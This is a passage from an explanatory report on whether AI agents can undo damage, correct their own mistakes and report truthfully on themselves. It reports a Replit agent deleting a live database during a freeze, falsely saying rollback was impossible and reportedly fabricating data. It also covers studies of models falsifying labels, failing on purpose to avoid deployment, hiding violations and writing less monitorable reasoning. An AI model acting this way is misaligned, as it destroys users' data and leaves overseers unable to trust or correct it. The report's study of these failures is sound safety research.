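On the banking tasks, the reminders fixed 13 of the 44 that failed with advice alone and broke 3 of the 39 that succeeded. That makes r about 30%, d about 8% and the threshold about 21%. The failure rate without reminders was 53%, above the threshold, so intervention was clearly worthwhile under these conditions. The 3 broken tasks received an average of 29 reminders, compared with 11 for the 13 fixed ones. Zhao and colleagues found that repeated reminders about a required action could make the agent start planning again when it should have acted. With GPT-5.4 as the agent, advice alone repaired 60% of failed banking tasks, and adding reminders raised this to 65%.

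AgentTether was applied only to tasks that had already failed, so p was 100% and the main danger in the formula, disrupting successful runs, did not arise. The benchmark also identified the failures and supplied evidence of what was wrong with the outcome. The shop would need its own reliable check to use the system safely on live requests.

Neither system would probably have noticed the coat refund. The agent didn't repeat itself, misuse a tool or ignore an instruction.

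### Undoing what the agent has done

By the time an alarm goes off, the agent may already have made changes. Warnings and restarts don't reverse those changes, so the operator needs a way to undo them.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of files, a database or the agent's context at a particular moment. Rolling back means restoring that copy. The harness or a person usually does this, but *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a recovery layer that gives the agent two rewind tools.

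A checkpoint can restore only what it covers. If the shop restored its order database to a checkpoint from before the coat refund, the database would show no refund, but the customer would still have the money. The next agent to handle the case might refund the customer again.

For effects outside the checkpoint, the shop needs a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets an earlier one. A design called a saga pairs each step of a process with a compensating action and carries these out in reverse order if a later step fails. Compensation often leaves something behind:

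| Agent's action | Can a checkpoint reverse it? | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes a customer record | Yes, if the checkpoint includes the record | Write the old value back | Decisions that people made using the wrong value |
| Pays a refund | No | Cancel the payment or ask for the money back | A customer who refuses to return it |
| Sends an email | No | Send a correction | A reader who acted on the first message |
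| Leaks private data | No | Change any exposed passwords | Copies that other people keep |

Mistaken emails, mistaken refunds and data leaks are easier to prevent than to reverse. A shop that uses an agent could hold emails for ten minutes and send refunds in a batch at the end of the day, so that it has time to cancel mistakes. Leaked data can't be recalled once someone outside has read it, so the only dependable protection is to control what the agent can read and where it can send data.

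In practice, recovery features often fail or only partly work. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, examined public evidence about 50 agent systems and found 128 reports of recovery features in real use. Only 19 described a full recovery, while 54 described a partial one and 45 a failure. Resuming from a checkpoint fully worked in one of 27 reports, and rolling back in one of 15. One user of the coding agent Aider ran its undo command on a bad edit and also lost their own unsaved work. In another product, Kilo Code, the revert function undid the main agent's edits but left those of its helper agents.

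These figures aren't failure rates, because most of the reports came only from public bug trackers, where people rarely write about an undo that worked. They do show that a harness's undo button can reverse too much or too little. Hapuarachchi also found no compensation for agents' outside actions in any of the 38 systems built for practical use. It had been tested in three of the 12 research systems, but there were no reports of those three being used outside benchmarks.

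### STRATUS and repair attempts that can be reversed

STRATUS shows what a system built around undo looks like. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, designed it to repair cloud services without a human engineer. Its agents detect a problem, diagnose it and try a remedy, and a separate undo agent reverses remedies that make things worse. To decide what counts as worse, STRATUS calculates

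severity = w₁·(active alerts) + w₂·(broken service agreements) + w₃·(unhealthy machines),

where the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive. Each attempt at a remedy goes as follows:

1. STRATUS records the state of the service and its severity.
2. One agent runs up to 20 commands while no other agent may change anything.
3. STRATUS measures the severity again. If it is the same or lower, the changes stay.
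4. If the severity is higher or the service has crashed, the undo agent reverses the changes, starting with the latest.

The severity after any completed attempt can't exceed its starting value, because STRATUS undoes any attempt that would leave it higher. In one example, an upgrade takes the severity from 15 to 22 and then down to 11, so STRATUS keeps it. A faulty upgrade raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then 30, so STRATUS reverses it and the severity returns to 15. The guarantee doesn't apply while an attempt is under way. Both upgrades begin by switching off every running copy of the service, which customers would notice.

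The guarantee depends on undo working perfectly. STRATUS therefore refuses commands it can't reverse, or replaces them with reversible ones. If an agent tries to delete a file, for example, STRATUS moves the file to a backup volume. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult when a command affects an application's own data or an outside service, and that their rules may miss some destructive commands.

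On two benchmarks of simulated cloud failures, STRATUS fixed at least 1.5 times as many problems as earlier agents using the same models, which included GPT-4o. STRATUS did better partly because it could try a remedy, reverse it and try another. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the field, identifies other cloud-operations agents in production use, but all the production reports come from the companies that built them.

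The shop could copy STRATUS's rule against irreversible commands, but it would need a different measure of severity. A wrong refund triggers no alerts and leaves every machine healthy, so STRATUS would not undo it.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a platform for building software by describing it to an AI, deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning nobody was supposed to change the live system. The agent could still change it, so the freeze depended on the agent following instructions.

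The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back, according to the technology blogger Vanlightly. The news site The Stack reported that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI systems, records that the agent had also reportedly fabricated data and test results.

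The platform's checkpoints preserved the data regardless of what the agent said could be recovered. An owner who trusted the agent might have given up on that data. After a damaging run, the owner should look for backups in the platform's own controls and treat the agent's advice about them as unverified.

Replit's rollback also discarded every change made after the checkpoint. That may be acceptable for one person's project, but a shop that rolled its database back by six hours would lose six hours of orders. To keep them, it would have to restore only the damaged records, or restore everything and re-enter the orders from another source.

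SFist (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones and improve its rollback feature. Separating the databases is the stronger protection, because an agent working on a development copy can't delete live data even if it ignores instructions.

### Limiting the damage from a single run

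The fourth condition for self-repair is that the system applies a change without doing worse damage. Current technology can come close to meeting this condition for a single run when all the effects stay inside systems the owner controls, a checkpoint covers them, and some outside measure shows whether things got worse. Once money, messages or data leave those systems, the owner can only limit the damage.

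Correcting the agent's reasoning during a run is less dependable. It helped when an earlier attempt was known to have failed and the harness could give the agent instructions on what to change. When the harness had only a prediction of failure, the correction often caused runs to fail that would have succeeded. A company with a reliable agent should therefore be reluctant to let a general-purpose monitor interrupt it.

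For the coat refund, the shop would do better to apply its 30-day rule just before the payment and hold any refund that breaks the rule until an employee reviews it. A false alarm would then not disturb the agent's reasoning. The shop should hold only a small share of payments, because people become careless when they have to approve too many requests. In one of Hapuarachchi's cases, a user of Google's Gemini CLI coding agent chose "allow always" for a stalled software installation, and the agent then ran a command that deleted files across the user's home folders.

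## Whether a model can find and fix its own mistakes

The shop would need fewer monitors if its agent noticed its own mistakes. Self-correction, in which a model finds and fixes errors in its own output, is the most direct form of self-repair. Researchers use the term for several procedures that differ in what information the model receives between its first and second attempts. Much of the disagreement about whether self-correction works comes from treating these procedures as the same.

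### Four kinds of self-correction

In the simplest procedure, the harness asks the agent to review its work and correct any mistakes before the payment at step 9. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction because the agent gets no new information. The agent could notice that it had misread the delivery date, which is in its context, but it couldn't discover the 30-day limit, because the limit doesn't appear there.

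An agent can also revise its work after feedback from a tool or a test. If the payment tool rejected the refund with a message that the limit is 30 days, the agent would probably refuse the refund. The agent would then have corrected a mistake that the payment tool had detected using the shop's rule.

An agent can also retry with a note that it wrote between attempts. After an employee marks the refund as wrong, the agent reads its failed run and writes itself a note, such as "check the date of a policy before relying on it", which the harness shows it on the next attempt. The advice is good, but the agent wrote it only because someone told it that the run had failed.

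Finally, a developer can train a model to correct itself. An agent built on such a model might open the 60-day page, remark that it looks old and search for a newer one. The agent can use its tools to check for mistakes without anyone asking for a review or telling it that it is wrong.

### The argument for a second look

Self-correction should improve a model's answers if three assumptions hold. The first is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. For example, finding the two prime factors of a large number is hard, but anyone can multiply two numbers to check them. The second is that the model will apply this ability to its own answers, and the third is that it can fix the wrong ones without spoiling the right ones.

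Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, ask why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the correct answer in the first place. One possible reply is that a model writes its answer one token at a time and can test the whole answer only once it is finished. That reply works for problems like factoring, where a wrong answer visibly fails a test, but not for the refund, where the finished answer looks fine.

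### Self-Refine and Reflexion

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) was one of two methods from 2023 that made self-correction popular. In this method, a model writes an answer, comments on it, and rewrites it using the comments, up to four times. In tests of GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on seven tasks, scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average.

The gains were largest where quality is a matter of preference. GPT-4's score for conversational replies, based on which version evaluators preferred, rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, while its score on school mathematics rose from 92.9% to 93.1%. The models could often fix a mistake once they knew there was one, but they rarely noticed it themselves. When ChatGPT commented on its own mathematics, it wrote that everything looked good in 94% of cases, although about a quarter of its answers were wrong. The improvement in mathematics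 grew to more than 5 points when an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong.

In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), when an evaluator decides that an attempt failed, the model reads the record of that attempt and writes a short note explaining the failure. The harness keeps the last few notes for later attempts. In the household game ALFWorld, agents with notes completed 130 of 134 tasks within 12 attempts, about 22 percentage points more than agents that retried without notes, so extra attempts don't explain the gain. But the game reported when a task was complete, so the agents knew when to stop.

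The agents also had outside help on the HotPotQA questions, because the harness compared each answer with the correct one and let the agent retry only if its answer was wrong. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 39% to 51%. Plain retries solved none of the questions that the agents had failed at first, so the notes were useful. But the shop couldn't check answers this way, because it has no answer key for a live request.

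For programming tasks, the model wrote its own tests and the harness ran them. Shinn and colleagues tried removing parts of the method on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust:

| Did the harness run tests? | Did the model write a reflection? | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 60% |
| No | Yes | 52% |
| Yes | No | 60% |
| Yes | Yes | 68% |

Each difference is only four problems, so chance could explain some of it, but the pattern fits the other results. Reflection without tests led the model to make harmful edits to working programs.

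A model that writes its own tests can repeat its mistakes in them. On one set of short Python problems, only 1.4% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, and Reflexion raised accuracy from 80% to 91%. On another set, 16.3% of the programs that passed were wrong, and accuracy fell from 80% to 77%. If the shop's agent wrote a test for its own refund, it would probably use the same 60-day limit, and the refund would pass.

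### Removing the answer key

Huang and colleagues tested how much of the early success depended on outside feedback. They asked each model to answer, review its answer, and answer again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the procedure stopped as soon as the answer matched the answer key. In the other, the model had to decide on its own whether to change its answer.

| Model | Questions | First answer | With the answer key | After two rounds without it |
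|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | School mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | Common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | HotPotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4 | School mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | Common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 | HotPotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

With the answer key, a model retried only the questions it had missed, so it could never change a right answer to a wrong one. Random guessing would also do well under those rules. The common-sense questions have five options, so guessing twice more without repeating a rejected answer would fix half of the mistakes on average. That would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached with the key.

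Without the answer key, accuracy fell in every row. The small drops for GPT-4 mean little, because Huang and colleagues tested it on only 100 HotPotQA questions and 200 of each other kind. GPT-3.5's drop on common-sense questions is far too large to be chance. Huang and colleagues suggest that several wrong options looked plausible, and that asking the model to find problems pushed it towards one of them.

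Huang and colleagues also found that a second pass can seem to improve a model's work when it only supplies information that the first prompt should have contained. In one of the Self-Refine tasks, the model had to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt didn't clearly require all of them. The feedback pointed out the missing ones. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the concepts on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%. If the shop wants its agent to check policy dates, it should put that in the original instructions instead of adding a review at the end.

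### When checking is easier

More recent results support the first premise for some tasks. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, chose tasks that differ in how easily a model can check an answer. In a SAT problem, the model has to set many variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Finding such a combination can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the list. Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, consists of expert-level questions that often offer no quick check. The models revised their answers without outside feedback:

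| Model | SAT, first answer | SAT, revised | Humanity's Last Exam, first answer | Humanity's Last Exam, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 9.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 11.0% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 13.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 16.5% | 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 34.2% | 35.4% |

The last row combines Gemini 3 Pro on SAT with the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on the exam. On SAT, revision turned at most 2.1% of any model's answers from right to wrong. On the exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, so revision raised its accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points.

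These results are more favourable than those of 2023. On average across the models, revision improved scores on every benchmark. But Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with other uses of the same computation, such as taking a majority vote over several first answers. They also found that revision hurt Claude Haiku 4.5's performance in Codenames, a game of giving one-word clues. The model changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

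In the refund case, the agent can easily confirm that 45 days is less than 60. But to check whether 60 is the right limit, it has to find the current policy, which is the task it failed at step 3, so checking for that mistake is no easier than getting the answer right.

### Errors a model misses in its own text

A model may fail to correct an error in its own text even when it knows enough to recognise it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing identical errors either in the model's own unfinished answer, which the model then continued, or in the user's message. For example, when a model's answer began with the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, the model stopped there without correcting it, but it corrected the same claim when it came from the user.

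Tsui measures the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's).

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning. At that rate, a model that recovered from 80% of errors in a user's message would recover from only about 28% of the same errors in its own answer. Two commercial models also had large blind spots, at 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

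The likely cause is training data. People who write example answers for models usually write polished ones, so the models see few examples of someone making a mistake and correcting it. In the ordinary training sets that Tsui examined, the typical example contained none of the words, such as "wait" or "however", that often introduce a correction. In two of the sets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 to 170 of them. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. But every answer in this test contained an error, so the result doesn't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

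Tsui inserted most of these errors, and the models' natural mistakes were much harder for them to catch. Even when Tsui presented the models' own earlier mistakes as a user's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to recognise the rest. Removing the blind spot would probably fix only a small share of the mistakes that models make in practice.

### Fixing some answers and spoiling others

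Reviewing every answer carries the same risk as interrupting every run. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested this with 29 open models on yes/no reading questions, school mathematics and cause-and-effect questions. Always accepting the revised answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. Accuracy fell most often on the reading questions, in 20 of 28 cases.

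The threshold formula for interventions applies here, with r as the share of wrong answers that revision fixes and d as the share of right answers it spoils. On the reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B fixed 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled 5.4% of its right ones, so revision would help only if the model got more than about 13% of the questions wrong. It got 10.7% wrong, and revision made its results slightly worse, fixing 122 answers and spoiling 159.

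Large gains can also be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B's score on school mathematics rose from 17% to 43% after revision. But GPT-3.5 had scored 76% on the same benchmark in 2023, so the low first score may reflect a poor initial prompt that revision partly made up for. Revision also changed 19% of the model's right answers to wrong ones.

One remedy is to revise only the answers that seem doubtful. Zhang trained classifiers to choose them from features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, always revising lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, but selective revision raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on the cause-and-effect questions, always revising raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while selective revision gained nothing. Zhang calls the classifier results exploratory because the surviving records don't show that every classifier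 was tested on fresh data.

### Training models to correct themselves

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes SCoRe, a method that trains a model on its own first and second attempts. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the trained model's second answers were 4.4 percentage points more accurate than its first. Most of the benefit of training came from a drop in the rate at which the model changed right answers to wrong ones, from 15.8% to 1.4%. The trained model still fixed only 14.5% of its wrong answers, up from 9.5% before training.

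The same experiments support the distinction between repairing other software and repairing oneself. Training a model on pairs of wrong and corrected answers made it nearly as good as SCoRe at fixing faulty programs it was given. But it became worse at correcting its own programs than it had been before this training.

Reasoning models take trained correction further by writing out a long chain of reasoning before answering, during which they can notice and reverse mistakes. Tsui found that their blind spot was small and sometimes negative, meaning they sometimes recovered more often from errors in their own text than from errors in a user's message. A small amount of training can produce part of this effect. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples that included corrections. Few of the examples were mathematical, but the model's blind spot on mainly mathematical problems shrank by 76%.

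If a model already corrects itself while reasoning, a separate review has less left to fix. This may be why Gemini Pro gained less than most of the weaker models, though it also had less room to improve on some tasks. In Zhang's test of Phi-4-reasoning-plus on 1,319 mathematics problems, the review corrected 27 wrong answers but made 31 correct ones wrong. Many of the model's chains of reasoning hit a length limit, so it might do better with a higher limit. However, *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that in small models, including reasoning models, past a certain point, longer self-correction is associated with lower accuracy. This could be partly because models write more when a question is harder.

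### Why a second copy of the same model is a weak check

The shop could have a second copy of the model review the agent's work in a separate conversation. This should avoid part of the blind spot, because the copy receives the work as someone else's text. But the copy has the same training, so it will often lack the same knowledge.

Suppose the agent makes 100 mistakes. An independent reviewer who catches 90% of them would leave 10. Tsui found that models caught only 4.3–10.8% of their own mistakes when these were presented as a user's. If the second copy did no better, it would leave 89 to 96. Tsui's models were answering mathematical and factual questions, so the figures don't predict results for refunds, but they show that a second reading can add little when both readers have the same gaps.

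Having copies of a model argue with one another doesn't solve this. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 answer school mathematics problems and then criticise each other's answers for two rounds. Accuracy rose from 76.7% for a single answer to 83.0%, using nine responses per problem, but a majority vote over nine separate answers reached 88.2%. Voting removes random mistakes, because they tend to differ from one answer to the next, but it can't remove a mistake that most of the copies make. If seven of nine copies open the outdated policy page, the majority will still favour the refund.

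A copy of the model may also be biased towards text like its own. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reports that models rated their own texts above texts that human annotators considered equally good. Fine-tuning that changed how well a model recognised its own text also changed how strongly the model favoured that text, which suggests that recognition contributes to the bias.

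The size of this self-preference bias is uncertain. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early studies did not separate bias from real differences in quality, since a model that writes better than the others is right to prefer its own answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) notes that many studies used the same group of models as both writers and judges, so each judge graded a different set of texts. Self-preference is a reason to avoid using a copy of a model as the only judge of its work, but the gaps in knowledge that the two share are probably the larger problem.

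A model from another developer might catch more mistakes, because its training differs. Its own mistakes may still overlap with the agent's, since developers train on much of the same public text. In the refund case, the choice of documents matters more than the model. A different model that searched the same collection could easily open the same 60-day page. A second copy of the agent's model would probably catch the mistake if the shop gave it the current policy.

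### Self-correction in current agents

Most of this evidence comes from models answering single questions. Agents have an advantage because they can look for new information during a run, but asking them to reflect on a failure has so far added little. Reflection did no better than a plain rerun in the experiment by Luan and colleagues, and barely better in the customer-service tests by Zhao and colleagues.

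Evidence from executed tests can support much better repairs. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DAAF*, built a separate system that chooses among prewritten changes to a telecom support agent's instructions, documents and settings. They trained it on replays that showed which changes had made tasks succeed. On 114 new tasks, its choices fixed 52 of the 83 failures and caused one of the 31 successes to fail. This isn't self-correction, because the agent did none of the diagnosis and the researchers wrote the changes. The tasks also differ from those in the reflection experiments, so the repair rates aren't directly comparable.

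Models have clearly improved at catching slips while they reason and at revising answers that they can check against explicit conditions. They are still unreliable at judging a finished answer when the check requires knowledge they lack. The experiments did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better, but reasoning alone would not let the shop's agent infer the 30-day limit from a page that gives 60 days.

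The shop should therefore base the review on evidence. Asking the agent whether it is sure about the refund encourages it to confirm its reasoning or abandon a correct answer. Instead, the harness could retrieve the limit from the shop's official policy record just before payment and require the agent to compare it with the limit it used. The agent would then have to explain why one document gives 60 days and the other 30.

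## Whether an agent can report truthfully on itself

If the shop asks its agent why it refunded the coat, the agent will give a reason that probably sounds sensible whether or not it is true. An agent that could truthfully report what it did, why, and how sure it was would save an engineer much of the search for the decisive step.

The model writes its explanation after it has acted. The harness adds the shop's question to the record of the run, and the model generates a likely answer, much as it would if the run belonged to another agent. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that training data contains many examples of people describing their own thoughts, so a model can imitate such descriptions without examining anything inside itself. Psychologists call an explanation made up in this way a confabulation. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel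 (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, cite a 1977 paper in which Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often confabulate the causes of their own behaviour.

### Conduct, reasons and internal state

An agent can report on its actions, its reasons or its internal state, and its operator can check some of these reports more thoroughly than others.

When an agent says "I looked up the order and opened one policy page," it is reporting its conduct, and anyone with the recorded trajectory can check the claim against the tool calls. When it says "I approved the refund because the limit is 60 days," it is reporting a reason. The trajectory shows that the agent opened a page with that limit, but it doesn't prove that the limit decided the outcome. The agent might have approved the refund anyway because the customer was insistent. When it says "I wasn't sure the page was current," it is reporting an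 internal state. That report concerns the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), which most companies that rent a model can't see.

### Training a model to confess

Agents can misreport even their own actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tests of this. The first uses coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty and counts misleading final messages, such as a claim to have run a check that the model never ran. The second sets a task that needs a web search, makes the search tool unavailable, and counts final messages that don't mention that the tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed about four times as often as Astra on the first test and ten times as often on the second. OpenAI ran both tests without the instructions its products normally use to discourage such claims, so the absolute rates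 would probably be lower in those products.

An agent that has made a false report may not correct it when questioned. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When questioned afterwards, Astra sometimes repeated the false claim or withheld the correction. Apollo also warned against reading much into the low rate, because Astra often wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested.

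OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train honest reporting directly. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answered a request, OpenAI used a system message to request a second output, the confession. The confession had to list the instructions the answer should have followed, assess whether it had followed each one, and note any uncertainties or difficult judgements. During training, a separate reward model scored the confession for honesty alone. That score never affected the reward for the main answer, and admitting to cheating did not reduce the model's reward.

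A model could in principle learn to deceive the confession judge as well. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect training to favour honesty instead. On a hard programming task, a real solution might have a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick a 50% chance, so training will favour the trick. A lie in the confession might also have a 50% chance of deceiving the judge, but a model that admits to the trick can point to the line of code where it used it. If the judge accepts that evidence more than half the time, training will favour the admission.

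One experiment tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, and the judge increasingly accepted them. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all its violations.

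OpenAI then used test sets unlike the training data, designed to provoke scheming, cheating, broken instructions and invented facts. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of all cases, including those where it didn't misbehave. The share of violations that it hid or missed depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would have been 11% if the model had misbehaved in 40% of cases, and 44% if it had misbehaved in 10%.

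Almost all the missed violations occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. This limits how much confessions can help the shop. The refund agent's confession would probably list "follow the returns policy" as an instruction and mark it as met, because 45 days is within the 60-day limit on the page it read. The confession would be most likely to expose the fault if the agent noted in its list of uncertainties that the page had no date.

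The reasoning behind the method also implies that an admission is worth more than a clean report. An engineer can check an admission by looking at the one step it names, but has to review the whole run to check a statement that nothing went wrong. Barak and colleagues add that a confession may cover the questions it was designed for and still leave out a problem nobody thought of.

The experiments were small by OpenAI's standards, and the company calls them a proof of concept. They cover a model's account of its latest answer, and an agent writing a confession about a 40-step run would have far more to get right.

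### Whether written reasoning gives the real reasons

It is easier to train a model to admit an action than to explain why it took it. In a follow-up analysis, Barak and colleagues found that confession training made the model more likely to admit misconduct on most test sets, but apparently less likely on one. In that test, the model learned that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to fail on purpose. In most of the confessions counted as misses, the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to stay below the threshold.

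The reasoning that a model writes before it acts might seem to solve the problem, since it comes before the decision. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it mentions what actually influenced the answer. They can test that by planting a hint:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint in the prompt that points to a different answer, such as a remark that an expert prefers option B.
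3. Keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the written reasoning mentions the hint.

If the model switches to B and justifies B entirely on its merits, its stated reasoning has left out a cause of the switch. The researchers also have to allow for switches that would have happened by chance, as they would when testing a repair.

The shop could run a similar test by adding "long-standing customer" to the order record in half of a set of otherwise identical test requests. If the agent approved more late returns for these customers while its reasoning cited only the policy, the shop would know the reasoning was incomplete. If the test found no such omission, the reasoning could still leave out influences that the shop hadn't tested.

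OpenAI has compared confessions with written reasoning on tests of this sort. A monitoring model read the confession, the reasoning, or both, and tried to detect influences such as a hint. In many cases it did worse with the confession than with the reasoning, although in some the confession helped. This is unsurprising, since the confession format asks about broken instructions, and following a hint may not break any.

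Written reasoning is therefore useful, but it may be getting less so. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor through its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning is less likely to reveal misconduct, and the model has more control over what it writes there. OpenAI also found that Astra can complete many more tasks than earlier models without writing any reasoning. Reasoning that shows no misconduct is therefore weaker evidence of good behavior than it was a few months earlier. This doesn't imply that Astra misbehaves more, since OpenAI judges it to be better behaved overall.

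### Injecting a concept and asking about it

To test whether a model can report on its internal state, an experimenter needs to know what that state is. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, solved this by creating the state himself. He recorded a model's activations as it prepared to answer "Tell me about bread", then subtracted its average activations for the same request about other words. The difference is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents "bread" inside the model. He told the model that he might inject a thought into its network, asked whether it detected one, and added the vector to its activations while it answered.

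A trial counted as a success only if the model's answer was coherent, reported an injected thought and named the right concept. The model also had to report the thought before using the word, so that it couldn't infer the injection from reading its own answer. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the test, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most effective layer and strength of injection. The production models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, but some variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals raised many.

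Those rates came from a model that had been told what to look for. When Lindsey instead asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it answered yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% with one. Only 2 of the 50 answers with an injection suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept.

Even with the better result, the model would be a weak fault detector. It reported an abnormal state only 20% of the time, so the lack of a report is little evidence that a run is normal. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials, which is more encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that false-alarm rate, if one run in 100 were abnormal and the model reported 20% of those, only about 6% of its reports would be right.

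In another experiment, more directly relevant to debugging, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked the model about it. The model called the word an accident. When he also injected the "bread" vector into the activations before that word, the model said it had meant to write the word and gave a reason. Its account of its intentions therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, as a truthful account should. But the reason it gave was false, because Lindsey had put the word there.

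### Objections to calling this introspection

Lindsey sets four requirements for introspective awareness. The model's description of its internal state must be accurate, and it must change if the state changes. The model must not have inferred the description by reading its own output, and it must internally represent the state as one of its own before describing it. He acknowledges that his experiments provide only indirect evidence for the last requirement, and that the vivid details in the models' answers may be invented.

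Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any layer. When it named a wrong one, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. If the model could partly perceive the injected concept, its wrong guesses should have resembled it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is odd and then make up what it is.

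The headline detection rates may also partly reflect a general tendency to say yes. At one setting, Qwen answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether the researchers had given it the feeling of having hands, and 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the same setting, it reported injected thoughts more often than it said yes to either question, so this tendency doesn't explain the whole effect.

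Singh and colleagues tested whether the models detect altered activations specifically or any unusual state. Lindsey's design can't separate the two, because the model's state is unusual in exactly the trials where its activations were altered. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when told to distinguish injections from the effects of the prompt. The models may therefore be detecting anything unusual, including unusual text. Singh and colleagues couldn't run the test on the Claude models, because only Anthropic can alter their activations.

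*Latent Introspection* (2026) argues in partial defence that a prompt also changes a model's activations, so a model that mistakes a prompt for an injection may have access to the change but be confused about its source. The paper concedes that a general signal of something unusual, combined with lingering effects of the injection, could explain its positive results.

The experiments affect how an engineer might read an agent's report, whether or not the agent's ability counts as introspection. An agent that says something seems wrong may be responding to a real irregularity in the input or in the model, but its account of what is wrong may be only a guess.

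### What a model can put into words

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which helps to explain why self-reports are so uneven. The researchers looked for the parts of a model's internal state that it can express in words. For each layer ℓ of the network they calculated

J_ℓ = average of (∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ),

where h_ℓ is the model's activations at that layer and h_final its activations at the last layer, from which it chooses the next token. The derivative measures how much a small change at layer ℓ would alter what the model goes on to say. Averaging over 1,000 prompts removes the peculiarities of any one text. The result links each word in the vocabulary to a pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. The researchers call the part of the internal state made up of a few of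 these patterns the J-space.

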